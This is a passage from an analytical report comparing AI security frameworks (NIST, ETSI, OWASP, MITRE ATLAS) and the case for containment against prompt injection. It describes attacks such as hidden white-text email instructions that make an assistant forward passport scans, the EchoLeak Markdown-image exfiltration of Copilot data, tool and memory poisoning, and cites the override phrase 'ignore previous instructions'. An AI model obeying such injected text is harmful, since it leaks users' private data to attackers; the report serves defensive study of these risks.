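Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and in mid-November NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". The review may be slow partly because the subject keeps changing. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the main themes of the January discussion.

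The Cloud Security Alliance published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025, with 243 controls in 18 areas. It is aimed at companies that build, host or use AI in the cloud, so a customer and a supplier can use it to agree on who is responsible for each control.

Europe also has a finished standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI. National standards bodies approved it by vote, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports. It builds on a specification that ETSI (2025) released that April, which has 13 principles and 72 more detailed provisions across five phases of a system's life. The standard also draws on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new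 European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

The Estonian edition of *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025) took effect on 31 December 2025. Its catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation, which suggests that companies will follow the standard mainly by choice or because a customer asks them to.

### Long lists and ticked boxes

Supporters of threat-informed defence object that a baseline gives a team too much to do and no guidance on where to begin. This is a fair criticism of NIST's outline, which names 59 controls, to be listed in the roughly alphabetical order of the SP 800-53 catalogue. Voltage controls come well before checks on user input to the model, so a team that worked down the list and ran out of time halfway would have protected its power supply but left its inputs unchecked.

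NIST says that overlays help organisations to prioritise "the most critical controls". This is partly right, because narrowing more than a thousand entries to 59 removes most of the work of selection. But an organisation with a small budget also needs to know which of the 59 to implement first, and the outline doesn't rank them.

The Profile comes closer. NIST's May slides give managing identities and credentials priority 1 for securing AI systems and priority 2 for using AI in defence. NIST refined these ratings in discussions with outside experts, so they reflect informed opinion rather than how often attackers exploit each weakness.

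Supporters of threat-informed defence also object that people mistake compliance for security. A company can pass an audit with a written policy that nobody follows, and managers who have paid for the audit may not want to hear that the system is still easy to attack. The danger is real, but threat-informed teams face it too, as Tarn found with its approval step. The remedy in both cases is to test the controls, and NIST's proposed list includes penetration testing. An auditor will learn much more from the results of those tests than from the policy.

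Baselines are also slow to change. Pillitteri concedes that NIST's standards can't keep pace with AI, and describes the new guidance as a way to add to the security that organisations already have. That is a reasonable defence of general controls such as least privilege, which don't need rewriting for every new attack, but it is weaker for the guidance on AI, which is the main thing an overlay adds and needs regular updates.

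### Known attacks inside the baseline

The two approaches overlap a good deal because people who write baselines have known attacks in mind. NIST makes each overlay by linking the attacks in its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, noting which controls an organisation should already have, and adjusting the controls for the use case. The outline gives attack numbers for all 11 of its detailed controls. The number for evasion attacks, NISTAML.022, appears beside four of them, so a company that reads about a new evasion attack knows which four to review first.

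The European standard was also a response to attacks on AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* mentions data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, which is hidden in material the model reads, among the risks behind it. The May slides on the Profile list two ATLAS mitigations as references for managing AI systems' credentials. SAFE-AI can be used to find the controls for a given attack or the attacks that a given control addresses.

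The overlays need to be kept up to date with the taxonomy. NIST's project page still lists the taxonomy's 2025 edition as a source for the overlays, but the agent overlay will presumably need the index of agent attacks from the draft that NIST released in November 2026.

Companies can also use threat data to decide which controls to put in place first, since the baseline doesn't rank them. Suppose a company uses the CV-screening system from NIST's outline and can afford to put 20 of the 59 controls in place this year. It finds reports of applicants hiding text in their CVs to raise their scores, so it starts with the controls on checking inputs and accepting only approved file formats. Copying the model through repeated queries is less of a concern, because each applicant sends one CV and never sees the score. The company leaves the controls against copying for next year's budget, and its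 auditor can see which 39 controls remain.

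## The case for limiting damage when attacks cannot be blocked

When the company chooses what to connect a language model to, it also determines how much damage an attack could do. Suppose its CV-screening system uses a language model, and an applicant's hidden text gets past the input checks. If the model can only give a recruiter a score, the applicant gets a better score than they deserve. If the model can also open other applicants' files and send email, the same text might make it send those files to a stranger.

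Some security specialists would therefore start with those connections. They assume some attacks will succeed and design the system so that the attacker gains little. This approach, called containment, makes the most sense against prompt injection, because nobody yet knows how to block it reliably.

### Why prompt injection is hard to fix

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an influential argument for containment, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, an NCSC technical director, warns security staff against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack that many of them know well.

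SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Some websites build these commands by pasting in text that a visitor typed, such as a surname. In an SQL injection, the visitor types a piece of SQL instead and can get the database to run it, which might expose all the data in the database. A parameterised query prevents this. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

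A language model has no such blank to fill, because the developer's instructions and a stranger's email reach it as a single sequence of text. Developers can mark the email as outside material, train the model to prioritise their own instructions, or run a detector on all input. David C thinks that such measures can make attacks harder, but that they all try to add a distinction the model doesn't enforce. Respan, a software company, reports that OWASP's newest entry on prompt injection also finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query.

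The mitigations that catalogues list for prompt injection make a successful attack less likely but do not remove the vulnerability. David C is most wary of filters that block known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the instruction in endless ways.

This argument is based on how today's models work, and David C says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. Somebody may yet build a model that keeps instructions and data apart, but a company choosing controls this year has to protect the models it can buy.

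David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a program tricked into using its special permissions for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer should assume that an attacker who can add text to the model's input can also use all of its tools.

The history of SQL injection gives some reason to hurry. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their software.

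### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026) still ranks prompt injection first in the new edition of its ten main risks for applications built on language models, published in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to restrict what the model may do and where its outputs may go.

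For the first time, OWASP based its ranking on incident records as well as its experts' votes. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a security testing company, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, found 6,639 detailed enough to classify, and gave this evidence a quarter of the weight in the ranking.

Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if the ranking had used only incident counts. OWASP thinks this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the counts would also be low if few attackers had tried it, or if people had recorded the incidents by their results, such as leaked data. OWASP's explanation also implies that prevention works fairly well for teams that put enough effort into it. Citadelo therefore still recommends input filtering,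 but as a lower priority.

Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in the announcement by OWASP (2026), calls it the risk on which expert opinion and incident data match most clearly. Citadelo reports that OWASP says this of sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. Zenity sells security for agents, so Citadelo's account is probably safer to rely on. Still, both risks concern what a model can reach, and both also rank high in the incident data, so their places on the list support containment better than prompt injection's first place does.

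### Ways to limit an agent

Least privilege is the simplest measure, and a team can apply it to an agent in several ways. It can remove a whole tool, remove some of a tool's functions, or limit the data that the remaining functions can access. OWASP also recommends that tools run with the permissions of the person making the request. Otherwise, an agent with its own powerful account might fetch a salary file for an employee who isn't allowed to open it. Tools that can do almost anything, such as run any command or fetch any web address, are best avoided because they are hard to restrict afterwards.

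The team can require a person's approval for actions that could do serious harm. Citadelo's list of such actions includes sending, deleting, paying, releasing code and changing permissions. Approval works only if the person looks at what they are approving, and Tarn's planners didn't always do so.

A stricter measure keeps untrusted text away from powerful tools. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger who emailed it search its customer database, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the database either. Ordinary software has to enforce the rule, since an attacker could get the model to ignore it.

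Researchers have found designs that recover some of the usefulness lost under the rule, which seems to exclude any assistant that reads mail and then acts on it. David C points to work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, who split the job between two models. One receives only the user's request and plans which tools to call. The other reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and returns facts for the first model's plan to use. A hidden instruction in an email can still corrupt those facts, for example by supplying a false meeting time, but it can't add a new step to the plan.

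The last measure is to avoid giving an agent three abilities at once: reading private data, taking in untrusted text and sending data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and guides such as HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* have adopted the name. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft, so a team can give up the one it needs least.

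The route by which stolen data leaves a system isn't always obvious. Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and documents. An attacker needed to send only one email, and nobody had to click on anything. When Copilot later read the email, hidden instructions made it collect private information and put it in an answer formatted with Markdown, a simple notation that can include pictures from outside addresses. If the stolen text is part of a picture's address, a program that fetches the picture also sends the text to whoever runs the server. Denying Copilot permission to send email would not have stopped this attack. Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025.

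### An assistant that can't send mail

Citadelo illustrates excessive agency with an email summariser, and extending the example slightly shows the effect of removing one permission. In this version, a letting agent's AI assistant summarises the morning's mail. It can read the mailbox, which contains scans of tenants' passports, and it can send messages because the supplier turned on sending by default.

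A letting agent's AI assistant receives an email about a flat. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to find the latest passport scan and forward it to an outside address. The assistant reads this with the rest of the email, treats it as part of its task and sends the scan, while the letting agent sees an ordinary summary.

Now suppose the assistant's login no longer had permission to send email. The model would be just as easy to trick and might still try to forward the scan, but the mail server would block the message. The scan would stay in the mailbox, and the log would show a failed attempt to send. David C recommends watching for such failures, since attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

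The office has to make this change in the login. If it only wrote "never send email" in the assistant's instructions, the assistant might still follow the attacker's text.

There are also settings between full access and none:

| What the assistant can do | What the hidden line can achieve | What the office gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail and send it as any employee | Forward the scan under the manager's name | Nothing |
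| Read mail and send it as the user | Forward the scan from the user's account | Sending on behalf of colleagues |
| Read mail and send after the user confirms | Forward the scan if the user approves without looking | The time spent checking |
| Read mail only | Distort the summary | All automatic sending |

Removing the permission makes the instruction to forward the scan harmless, but the assistant still isn't trustworthy. Even in the last row, the office should make sure that summaries don't load outside pictures, because loading them would leave the EchoLeak route open. A distorted summary can also do harm if, for example, it says that a landlord has changed bank accounts and somebody pays rent to a thief.

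### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026 NIST announced that one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep an AI system within its operator's policy. The proof, published that May in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

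*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with an idealised system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. Vassilev then defines a checker as a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and outputs "yes" only if the statement is true and the proof verifies it. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement that it can't verify, whatever proof it receives.

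The statement in question is "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits", and the argument runs like this:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many blocked prompts, so the statement must be true of some of them.
2. Suppose the checker could verify it for one. Then a program could search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker answers "yes".
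3. That search program consists of some fixed code and the number n. If n is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits. If the fixed code takes 10,000 bits, the whole program has about 10,020.
4. So a program of about 10,020 bits outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, and the checker can therefore never verify the statement.

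A second theorem is meant to cover real systems, which accept prompts only up to a fixed length, called the context window. The number of possible prompts is then finite, though far too large to test them all. This theorem has weaker support because the contradiction needs the fixed code, including the checker, to be shorter than n, while n can't be much larger than the longest prompt. A checker that is itself a language model can be far longer than any prompt that fits in the window.

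The theorems also don't establish NIST's headline. The unverifiable statement is about the length of computer programs, and x is a prompt that the policy already blocks. Vassilev concludes from this that some prompts will evade any policy, but doesn't separately prove that step. Taken literally, the conclusion can't be right, since nobody could jailbreak a chatbot that refused every message. It needs a condition that the system be useful, which the theorems don't include.

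Vassilev's discussion of language supports the conclusion better. A request to explain how people break bank encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief, and the text may contain nothing that lets a filter distinguish them. Attackers can also use poetry, role-play, or a slow build-up over many messages. Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on agents nearly always succeeded, and a later section covers such measurements.

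### Why NIST wants constant updating

Vassilev recommends that organisations keep red teams searching for new adversarial prompts, update the guardrails whenever the teams find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof does not show how to construct a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder. Vassilev aims to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

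This counts against treating a catalogue as complete. Even if ATLAS were perfectly up to date, a team with a control for every technique in it would have no grounds for saying that its chatbot is safe from prompt injection. But MITRE has never offered ATLAS as a list of every possible attack, and the paper's practical advice favours catalogues that people keep updating. Vassilev notes that hackers who find a weakness in one company's system soon try it on others, which is the best reason for companies to share news of attacks.

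Vassilev and David C seem to disagree about how useful known adversarial prompts are. Vassilev expects that adding them to the policy may help, while David C distrusts lists of known bad text. Both can be right if teams use the prompts in different ways. A filter that looks for one exact wording will miss other wordings, but a red team can rewrite a known prompt in many ways and test which versions still work. ATLAS suits red teaming because it describes methods and leaves the wording to the tester.

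Neither theorem shows that containment fails. Vassilev's definition of guardrails is broad enough to include access rules and approval steps, but the mail server in the letting agent's office blocks every message the assistant tries to send, so it doesn't need to detect whether a prompt is malicious.

### What known attacks add to containment

Supporters of threat-informed defence can fairly reply that their catalogues already contain advice on limiting damage. One mitigation in MITRE's report on the OpenClaw agent is to restrict tools while the agent handles untrusted data, which is close to Willison and Bista's rule. SAFE-AI lists least privilege as a control for a quarter of its threats. OWASP links its list to ATLAS, so a reader can go from a known technique to containment advice and back. Supporters of baselines can also claim this advice, since David C arranges the NCSC's advice to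 match ETSI's baseline specification.

They can also point out that "limit the damage" is hard to act on without examples. An agent may have dozens of permissions, and a nervous designer could find a reason to remove any of them, but a known attack shows which ones mattered. After EchoLeak, a team knows to check whether its assistant's answers can load pictures, which few people would have thought of as a permission. Wiz also mentions ten hidden instructions that the security company Forcepoint found in real use in April 2026, some in web page text that browsers don't display and some in white layers of PDF files. These examples show a team which of its agent's inputs a stranger can write to.

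Catalogues can help a team choose which permission to remove. Once the permission is removed, the protection, like that of a good baseline control, doesn't depend on the catalogue being current.

Limiting damage does little against some attacks because they work through the output the system is meant to produce. If an applicant hides text in a CV to get a higher score, the company can't block the score, because producing scores is the system's whole purpose. The company can have a person check the results, but if that person has to read every CV, the system saves very little work.

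### The cost in usefulness

Every measure here stops AI agents from doing some of the work people buy them for. Without automatic sending, the letting agent has to write or at least send every reply. If the AI could send replies once the letting agent confirmed them, confirming 60 a day at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Separating private data, untrusted text and the ability to send data out is harder still for an AI customer service agent, whose job is to read strangers' messages, look up their accounts and answer them.

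A company whose AI agent handles customer accounts can narrow the agent's permissions instead of removing them. The agent could open only the account of the customer who has logged in, and reply only to that customer. An attacker who wrote to the agent would then get back only information about their own account. The agent keeps most of its usefulness, but engineers have to build the restriction for each system, and it fails if a hidden instruction reaches the agent through a document in someone else's account.

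The first few permissions can often be removed without affecting anyone's work. Tarn's planners, for example, lost nothing when the security team restricted their agent's ability to run commands. After that, each restriction takes away something people use. They notice the loss every day but may never see the attack that the restriction prevents. Managers will be tempted to restore permissions one at a time, each for a good reason. For the hardest cases, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

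## Does the catalogue keep up with attackers?

Removing an assistant's permission to send mail gives the same protection whether or not anyone has catalogued the attack, but a company that picks its controls from ATLAS depends much more on the catalogue. If an attack has no entry, the company's mapping has no row for it, and nobody will spot the gap by checking the table.

How much this matters depends on how many attacks are missing from ATLAS and how long it took to add the ones it includes. The number missing is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of attacks to compare with ATLAS. Researchers can instead write their own list of threats and check how much of it ATLAS addresses.

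### A test with 193 threats

A study from March 2026 catalogued threats to multi-agent systems, in which several agents share memory, exchange messages and hand each other tasks. The researchers compiled a technical description of how companies build such systems. They then used generative AI to suggest what could go wrong, had experts check the suggestions, and sorted the results into 193 threats in nine categories.

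Next, the researchers scored 16 security frameworks against every threat. A framework got 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. They counted a threat as addressed if the framework scored at least 2 for it.

By this measure ATLAS addressed 52.8% of the threats (about 102) and scored 3 on about 19. It ranked fourth. OWASP's guidance on agents ranked first with 65.3%, and the lowest-scoring framework had 6.2%.

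Across all 16 frameworks, the worst-covered category was non-determinism, meaning that a model can respond differently to the same input, with an average score of 1.23. The next worst were data leakage, at 1.34, and attacks that exploit trust between agents, at 1.37. ATLAS scored highest in that last category, with an average of 2.09.

The 52.8% is a share of 193 threats that people and a language model thought of by studying designs, so it doesn't show that ATLAS misses half of all attacks. The researchers warn that a threat on the list may not match any confirmed weakness or observed attack. Some of the items don't belong in a catalogue of attacker behaviour. Non-determinism, which includes variation in how an agent's planning algorithm works, accounts for 34 of the 193. It makes a system harder to test, but it isn't something an attacker does, so ATLAS would score lower for omitting it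 even if it listed every attack ever carried out.

The scores also combine whether a framework describes a threat with whether it offers a good remedy. And they depend on judgement, since somebody had to choose a 1, 2 or 3 for each of 3,088 pairs of threat and framework.

### The release that the researchers scored

The study tested ATLAS on threats to groups of agents. It describes a version with 14 tactics and refers to the spring 2025 release. MITRE didn't add its first large set of agent techniques until that September, so the tested version predates most of ATLAS's entries on agents. It was almost a year old when the study was published. The OWASP guidance that came first included OWASP's list of agent risks for 2026.

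MITRE's September additions on data theft and memory poisoning relate directly to two of the study's categories. If the study were repeated today, ATLAS would probably score higher in both, but probably not in non-determinism.

The old score still reflects a real problem. A team securing a group of agents in the summer of 2025 had only the older version to work from, and any team that relies on SAFE-AI still uses a table of about that age.

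### Growth since 2021

ATLAS has grown a great deal, and most of the growth is recent:

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 69 | 57 |
| August 2026 | 101 | 77 | not given |

The first two rows come from MITRE's release notes and the third from Vectra AI. The May figures combine MITRE's data file with CyberDefenders' counts. The August figures come from *What is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), a guide by Expel, which monitors other companies' networks for attacks.

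MITRE added 36 techniques in the 51 months to September 2025 and 35 in the next eight months. From May to August 2026, the number of techniques stayed the same, while the number of sub-techniques rose by about eight. MITRE may have caught up on the main methods and now be filling in variants, or the people who maintain the catalogue may have done less work on it that summer.

These counts are a loose measure of how many attacks ATLAS describes. AI Agent Context Poisoning, for example, counts as three entries because MITRE lists the technique itself and two sub-techniques, one for an agent's memory and one for a single conversation. Other additions, such as Escape to Host, were known in security before ATLAS included them.

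MITRE increased the number of techniques in ATLAS by about half between the September 2025 and May 2026 releases. A supporter of ATLAS can read the table as a fast repair, made after companies began using agents widely and attacks on agents followed. A sceptic can read it as proof that the earlier release had gaps. A team that had carefully put controls in place for every entry in that release would have had no way to tell that techniques were missing.

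Each reading can be true of some entries. An attack's absence from the catalogue in September 2025 was a failure if researchers had shown the attack in 2023, but not if they first showed it in October 2025. The totals don't show how old each attack was when MITRE added it, so they can't be used to tell these cases apart.

### How late some entries were

A few techniques have enough dates to estimate the delay between demonstration and cataloguing. The delayed-instruction attack on Google's Gemini was demonstrated in February 2024. The closest addition in MITRE's September 2025 release, a sub-technique for prompt injections triggered by a later event, came 19 months after that.

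MITRE's ATLAS was also slow to add the attack through tool descriptions, which Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025. The September release did not add it, so the delay was at least five months. ATLAS now lists the attack under AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

In both cases ATLAS already had a more general entry. A team reading it in early 2025 would have found prompt injection and LLM Plugin Compromise, and might have chosen sensible controls from those. But the team would have missed details, such as the need to keep an agent's restrictions on after it has read a stranger's email.

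General entries can also predate attacks on specific products. When HiddenLayer showed in February 2026 that a web page could plant lasting instructions in OpenClaw, the technique, Modify AI Agent Configuration, had been in ATLAS for about five months. MITRE could therefore use an existing entry to analyse an attack on a new product. However, its OpenClaw report still included no mitigation for that technique.

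Two delays and one early entry are far too few to estimate a typical delay. They are also only the cases where somebody recorded a date. Earlier demonstrations may have gone unnoticed, in which case the true delays are longer.

ATT&CK should be slower than ATLAS to add new attacks because it relies on observed ones. Its October 2026 release added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese security news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). ATLAS had listed data theft through an agent's tools 13 months earlier, so a team that used only ATT&CK would have waited about a year longer for it. Part of the difference may be that MITRE left AI to ATLAS for a while.

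### How much a delay matters

A late catalogue entry does the most harm when attackers use new methods, but in ordinary security they often don't need to. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that in recent break-ins by AI agents, "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers had become faster and more persistent, at low cost.

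Those attacks were on ordinary internet-facing systems. If attackers treat AI systems the same way, an old catalogue entry will stay useful for years, because people will keep trying the old method on companies that haven't defended against it. But faster attackers leave a company less time between the publication of a new method and its first use against that company. A 19-month delay is therefore a bigger problem now than when attackers took months to copy each other.

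### Cisco's criticism

In December 2025, the networking and security company Cisco published its own catalogue of AI risks, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*. In it, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that ATLAS, OWASP's lists and NIST's taxonomy each cover "only slices" of the subject. They wanted a framework that would anticipate emerging risks as well as measure existing ones.

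One limit of ATLAS is that even its lowest level of evidence, Feasible, requires that someone has made the technique work in research. The catalogue therefore leaves out any attack that nobody has tried, even if it is easy to imagine and likely to work.

Chang and colleagues also compare the frameworks in a seven-row table. ATLAS gets "Yes" for AI security, "Partial" for the system's life cycle and for supply chains, and "No" for the other four, including multi-agent systems and tools. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" in all seven, which is not surprising because Cisco chose the rows and sells AI security products.

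Some of the "No" ratings are fair but don't show that ATLAS has fallen behind attackers. ATLAS doesn't catalogue harmful content, for which Cisco has 25 categories, because a model can produce a hateful essay without being attacked. The "No" for multi-agent systems and tools is harder to accept. Three months earlier, MITRE had published entries on calling an agent's tools, stealing data through them and finding out how they are defined. The March 2026 study, which used an even older version of ATLAS, ranked it first of 16 frameworks on attacks that exploit trust between agents. Chang and colleagues may have meant that ATLAS has few entries on agents attacking each other, but "Partial" would have described that better.

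Cisco's catalogue isn't much larger than ATLAS, which Cisco criticises. Cisco's has 152 entries (40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques), while ATLAS had 140 that November. The two catalogues divide up attacks differently, so these totals don't show which covers more. They do suggest that neither is close to complete, unless there are only about 150 kinds of attack on AI.

### Attacks that nobody reports

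MITRE can only add attacks it hears about. The ShadowRay attacks went on for seven months before they became public, so more frequent catalogue releases could not have included them sooner. Some victims may never publish anything about the attacks on them.

NIST published IR 8621, its report on managing AI incidents, in November 2026. It draws on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST lists sharing incident information as an area for future work, along with monitoring, collecting evidence, and clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop, deploy and use a model.

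The items on that list are probably connected. A company can't describe an attack that its logs didn't record, and it may never see its model supplier's records. Even a company that has all the evidence may prefer not to disclose the attack.

New reporting rules won't automatically help the catalogue either. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish sharing, which is a continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, from reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body. ATLAS needs sharing, because a notice could stay in a regulator's files without any other company learning how the attack worked.

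NIST plans to deal with attacks on AI separately from other incidents. Its opening slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe one line of work that will update incident response practices for attacks and another that will cover misuse and malfunctions. This separation should help MITRE, because the public databases now mix attacks with accidents. The slides also list ATLAS among existing resources, so if investigators come to describe incidents in ATLAS's terms, their findings will be easier to add to it.

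### MITRE's replies

MITRE's supporters have answers to much of this criticism. ATLAS now has monthly releases, a rapid-response process for major incidents, and a policy of accepting research demonstrations. Cunningham and Dotter also describe new ways for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

Monthly releases are a clear improvement. MITRE's list shows 18 updates between June 2021 and October 2025, about one every three months, with a seven-month gap in 2024. But the schedule explains only part of the delays. MITRE published five other updates between the Gemini demonstration and the entry on triggered prompt injections. Any of them could have included the technique if somebody had noticed the demonstration, judged it a separate method and written it up. More frequent releases don't speed up that work, though more contributors might.

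Judging by OpenClaw, the rapid response process seems to work well, since MITRE published its analysis within a week of the last demonstration. But OpenClaw was famous, and a flaw in an obscure tool that only a few hospitals use is unlikely to get the same treatment.

The best answer to the criticism that ATLAS only looks backwards is its policy of including attacks found through research. Zenity, which helped write the first 14 agent entries, based them on its own research and other published work, so MITRE didn't have to wait for real attacks. There is some evidence that this gives defenders a head start. MITRE listed the poisoning of an agent's memory in September 2025, and an unsigned online guide to ATLAS reports that Microsoft confirmed the technique in real attacks in February 2026. If those dates are right, a team that read the new entries promptly had about five months to prepare.

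If MITRE added every plausible threat to ATLAS, including attacks that people have only imagined, the catalogue would be more complete but much less useful for deciding what to do first. The multi-agent researchers included imagined attacks and listed 193 threats for one kind of system, so a catalogue built that way for all of AI might run to thousands. Teams turn to ATLAS because it is short and each entry has worked at least once. For attacks that nobody has demonstrated yet, a baseline of general controls is probably the better protection.

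### What would settle it

To test this fairly, researchers could take an old release of ATLAS, say from January 2026, and collect every attack on an AI system reported in the following six months, using sources that MITRE doesn't control. Two people would then try to match each attack to an entry in that release. The share without a good match would show how much a team relying on ATLAS would have missed. Researchers could also measure how long MITRE took to add suitable entries for the unmatched attacks.

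The result depends heavily on where the sample of attacks comes from. A sample from conference talks would favour clever new methods, while one from company logs would include many more dull old ones. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a sample of the second kind, made up of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Those people were using AI to attack, rather than attacking AI systems, so the sample can't test ATLAS. A similar collection of attacks on models and agents could, and the large AI companies are in the best position to assemble it.

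Researchers could also estimate how many attacks are missing from every list, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose ATLAS describes 100 kinds of attack, a second catalogue describes 50, and 40 appear in both. The second catalogue has then found 40 of the 100 attacks in ATLAS. If it finds attacks at the same rate elsewhere, its 50 are 40% of the total, which must be about 125:

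total ≈ (100 × 50) ÷ 40 = 125

The two catalogues together describe 110 attacks, so about 15 would be missing from both. This estimate works only if the catalogues are independent. Real catalogues overlap more than independent ones would, because their writers read the same research and borrow from one another, so the estimate will be too low. An attack that its victims keep secret is also unlikely to appear in any catalogue. The estimate would still be useful as a minimum.

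MITRE could make the delays much easier to study by adding to each entry the date someone first publicly demonstrated the technique. Its release notes already record when entries were added, so anyone could then calculate the delays for the whole catalogue.

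## Do different assessors reach the same mapping?

Even if ATLAS listed every attack, two teams could still match the same report to different entries. Tarn's two security staff disagreed about how to label one sentence about OpenClaw, but they could settle it because they worked in the same office. Two companies that share a report, or a company and its auditor, may never notice that their choices differ.

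Assessors can also disagree about whether a control is strong enough to count. Tarn's planners sometimes approved messages without checking them, so one auditor might give Tarn full credit for having the approval step and another might give it none. Most of the evidence on naming techniques comes from ATT&CK, which people have used longer than ATLAS. The best evidence on judging controls comes from a scoring method built on ATLAS.

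### One command, three products

Many companies use security products that monitor their computers and raise an alert when a program behaves suspiciously. Vendors write the products' detection rules and usually label each one with ATT&CK techniques. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) compared the rules of three products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as they stood in October 2022.

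Thirty-seven named threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, had rules in at least two of the products. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched perfectly for only one threat. For the hacking group FIN7, the three vendors used 14 techniques between them and agreed on none.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement. A group like FIN7 does many things, so one vendor's rule may detect its phishing emails and another's its data theft. Virkud and colleagues therefore also compared rules that detect the same behaviour. In one case, a single Windows command would set off a rule in all three products. The command writes to a named pipe, a channel that programs use to exchange data, and attackers use it to take over another user's permissions. Carbon Black and Elastic label it Access Token Manipulation. Splunk uses two other labels, one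 for running commands and one for creating or changing a system process. Each label reasonably describes part of what happened.

In another case, Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses, but their labels imply different goals. Elastic's label suggests that the attacker is sending orders to a machine they control, while Splunk's suggests that they are stealing data. An analyst's conclusion from the same log entry could therefore depend on which product the company bought.

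A member of MITRE's staff told Virkud and colleagues that inconsistent labels may not be a problem, and that the variety could even be good. That seems right for an experienced analyst who uses the label to help explain an alert. It seems less true when a company counts labels to measure its coverage, because two products that detect the same command can get credit for different techniques. A firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers tend to read 90% coverage as "90% secure". The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has since proposed measures of how deep and effective detection is, to use alongside the count of techniques.

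### Attack or ordinary work

Sometimes analysts agree about what happened but not about whether it was an attack. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls a technique ambiguous when its visible traces don't reveal the person's intent. For example, an attacker might look up a computer's network settings to plan the next move, while an administrator might do the same to fix a fault. If one analyst records a technique and another records nothing, their mappings will differ even though both read the log correctly.

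Feffer and colleagues recommend that analysts decide by looking at reports of threats to their own industry, other techniques that occurred around the same time, and details of the event, such as who did it, when, and on which machine.

The same problem arises with AI agents. Tarn's agent sends files all day, and a log entry for a sent file looks the same whether a planner requested it or a hidden instruction triggered it. An analyst who can see that the agent had just read a stranger's email has much more evidence about the cause, but only if the log records what the agent read.

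In a follow-up, *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) work out the smallest set of logs a team needs to detect such techniques. They score each log source on six qualities, including how much irrelevant data it produces and how easily an attacker could avoid appearing in it. They then use an AI model to extend the scoring to more cases. This should help two analysts start from the same evidence, although they may still interpret it differently.

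### How often trained people agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two people would get by luck:

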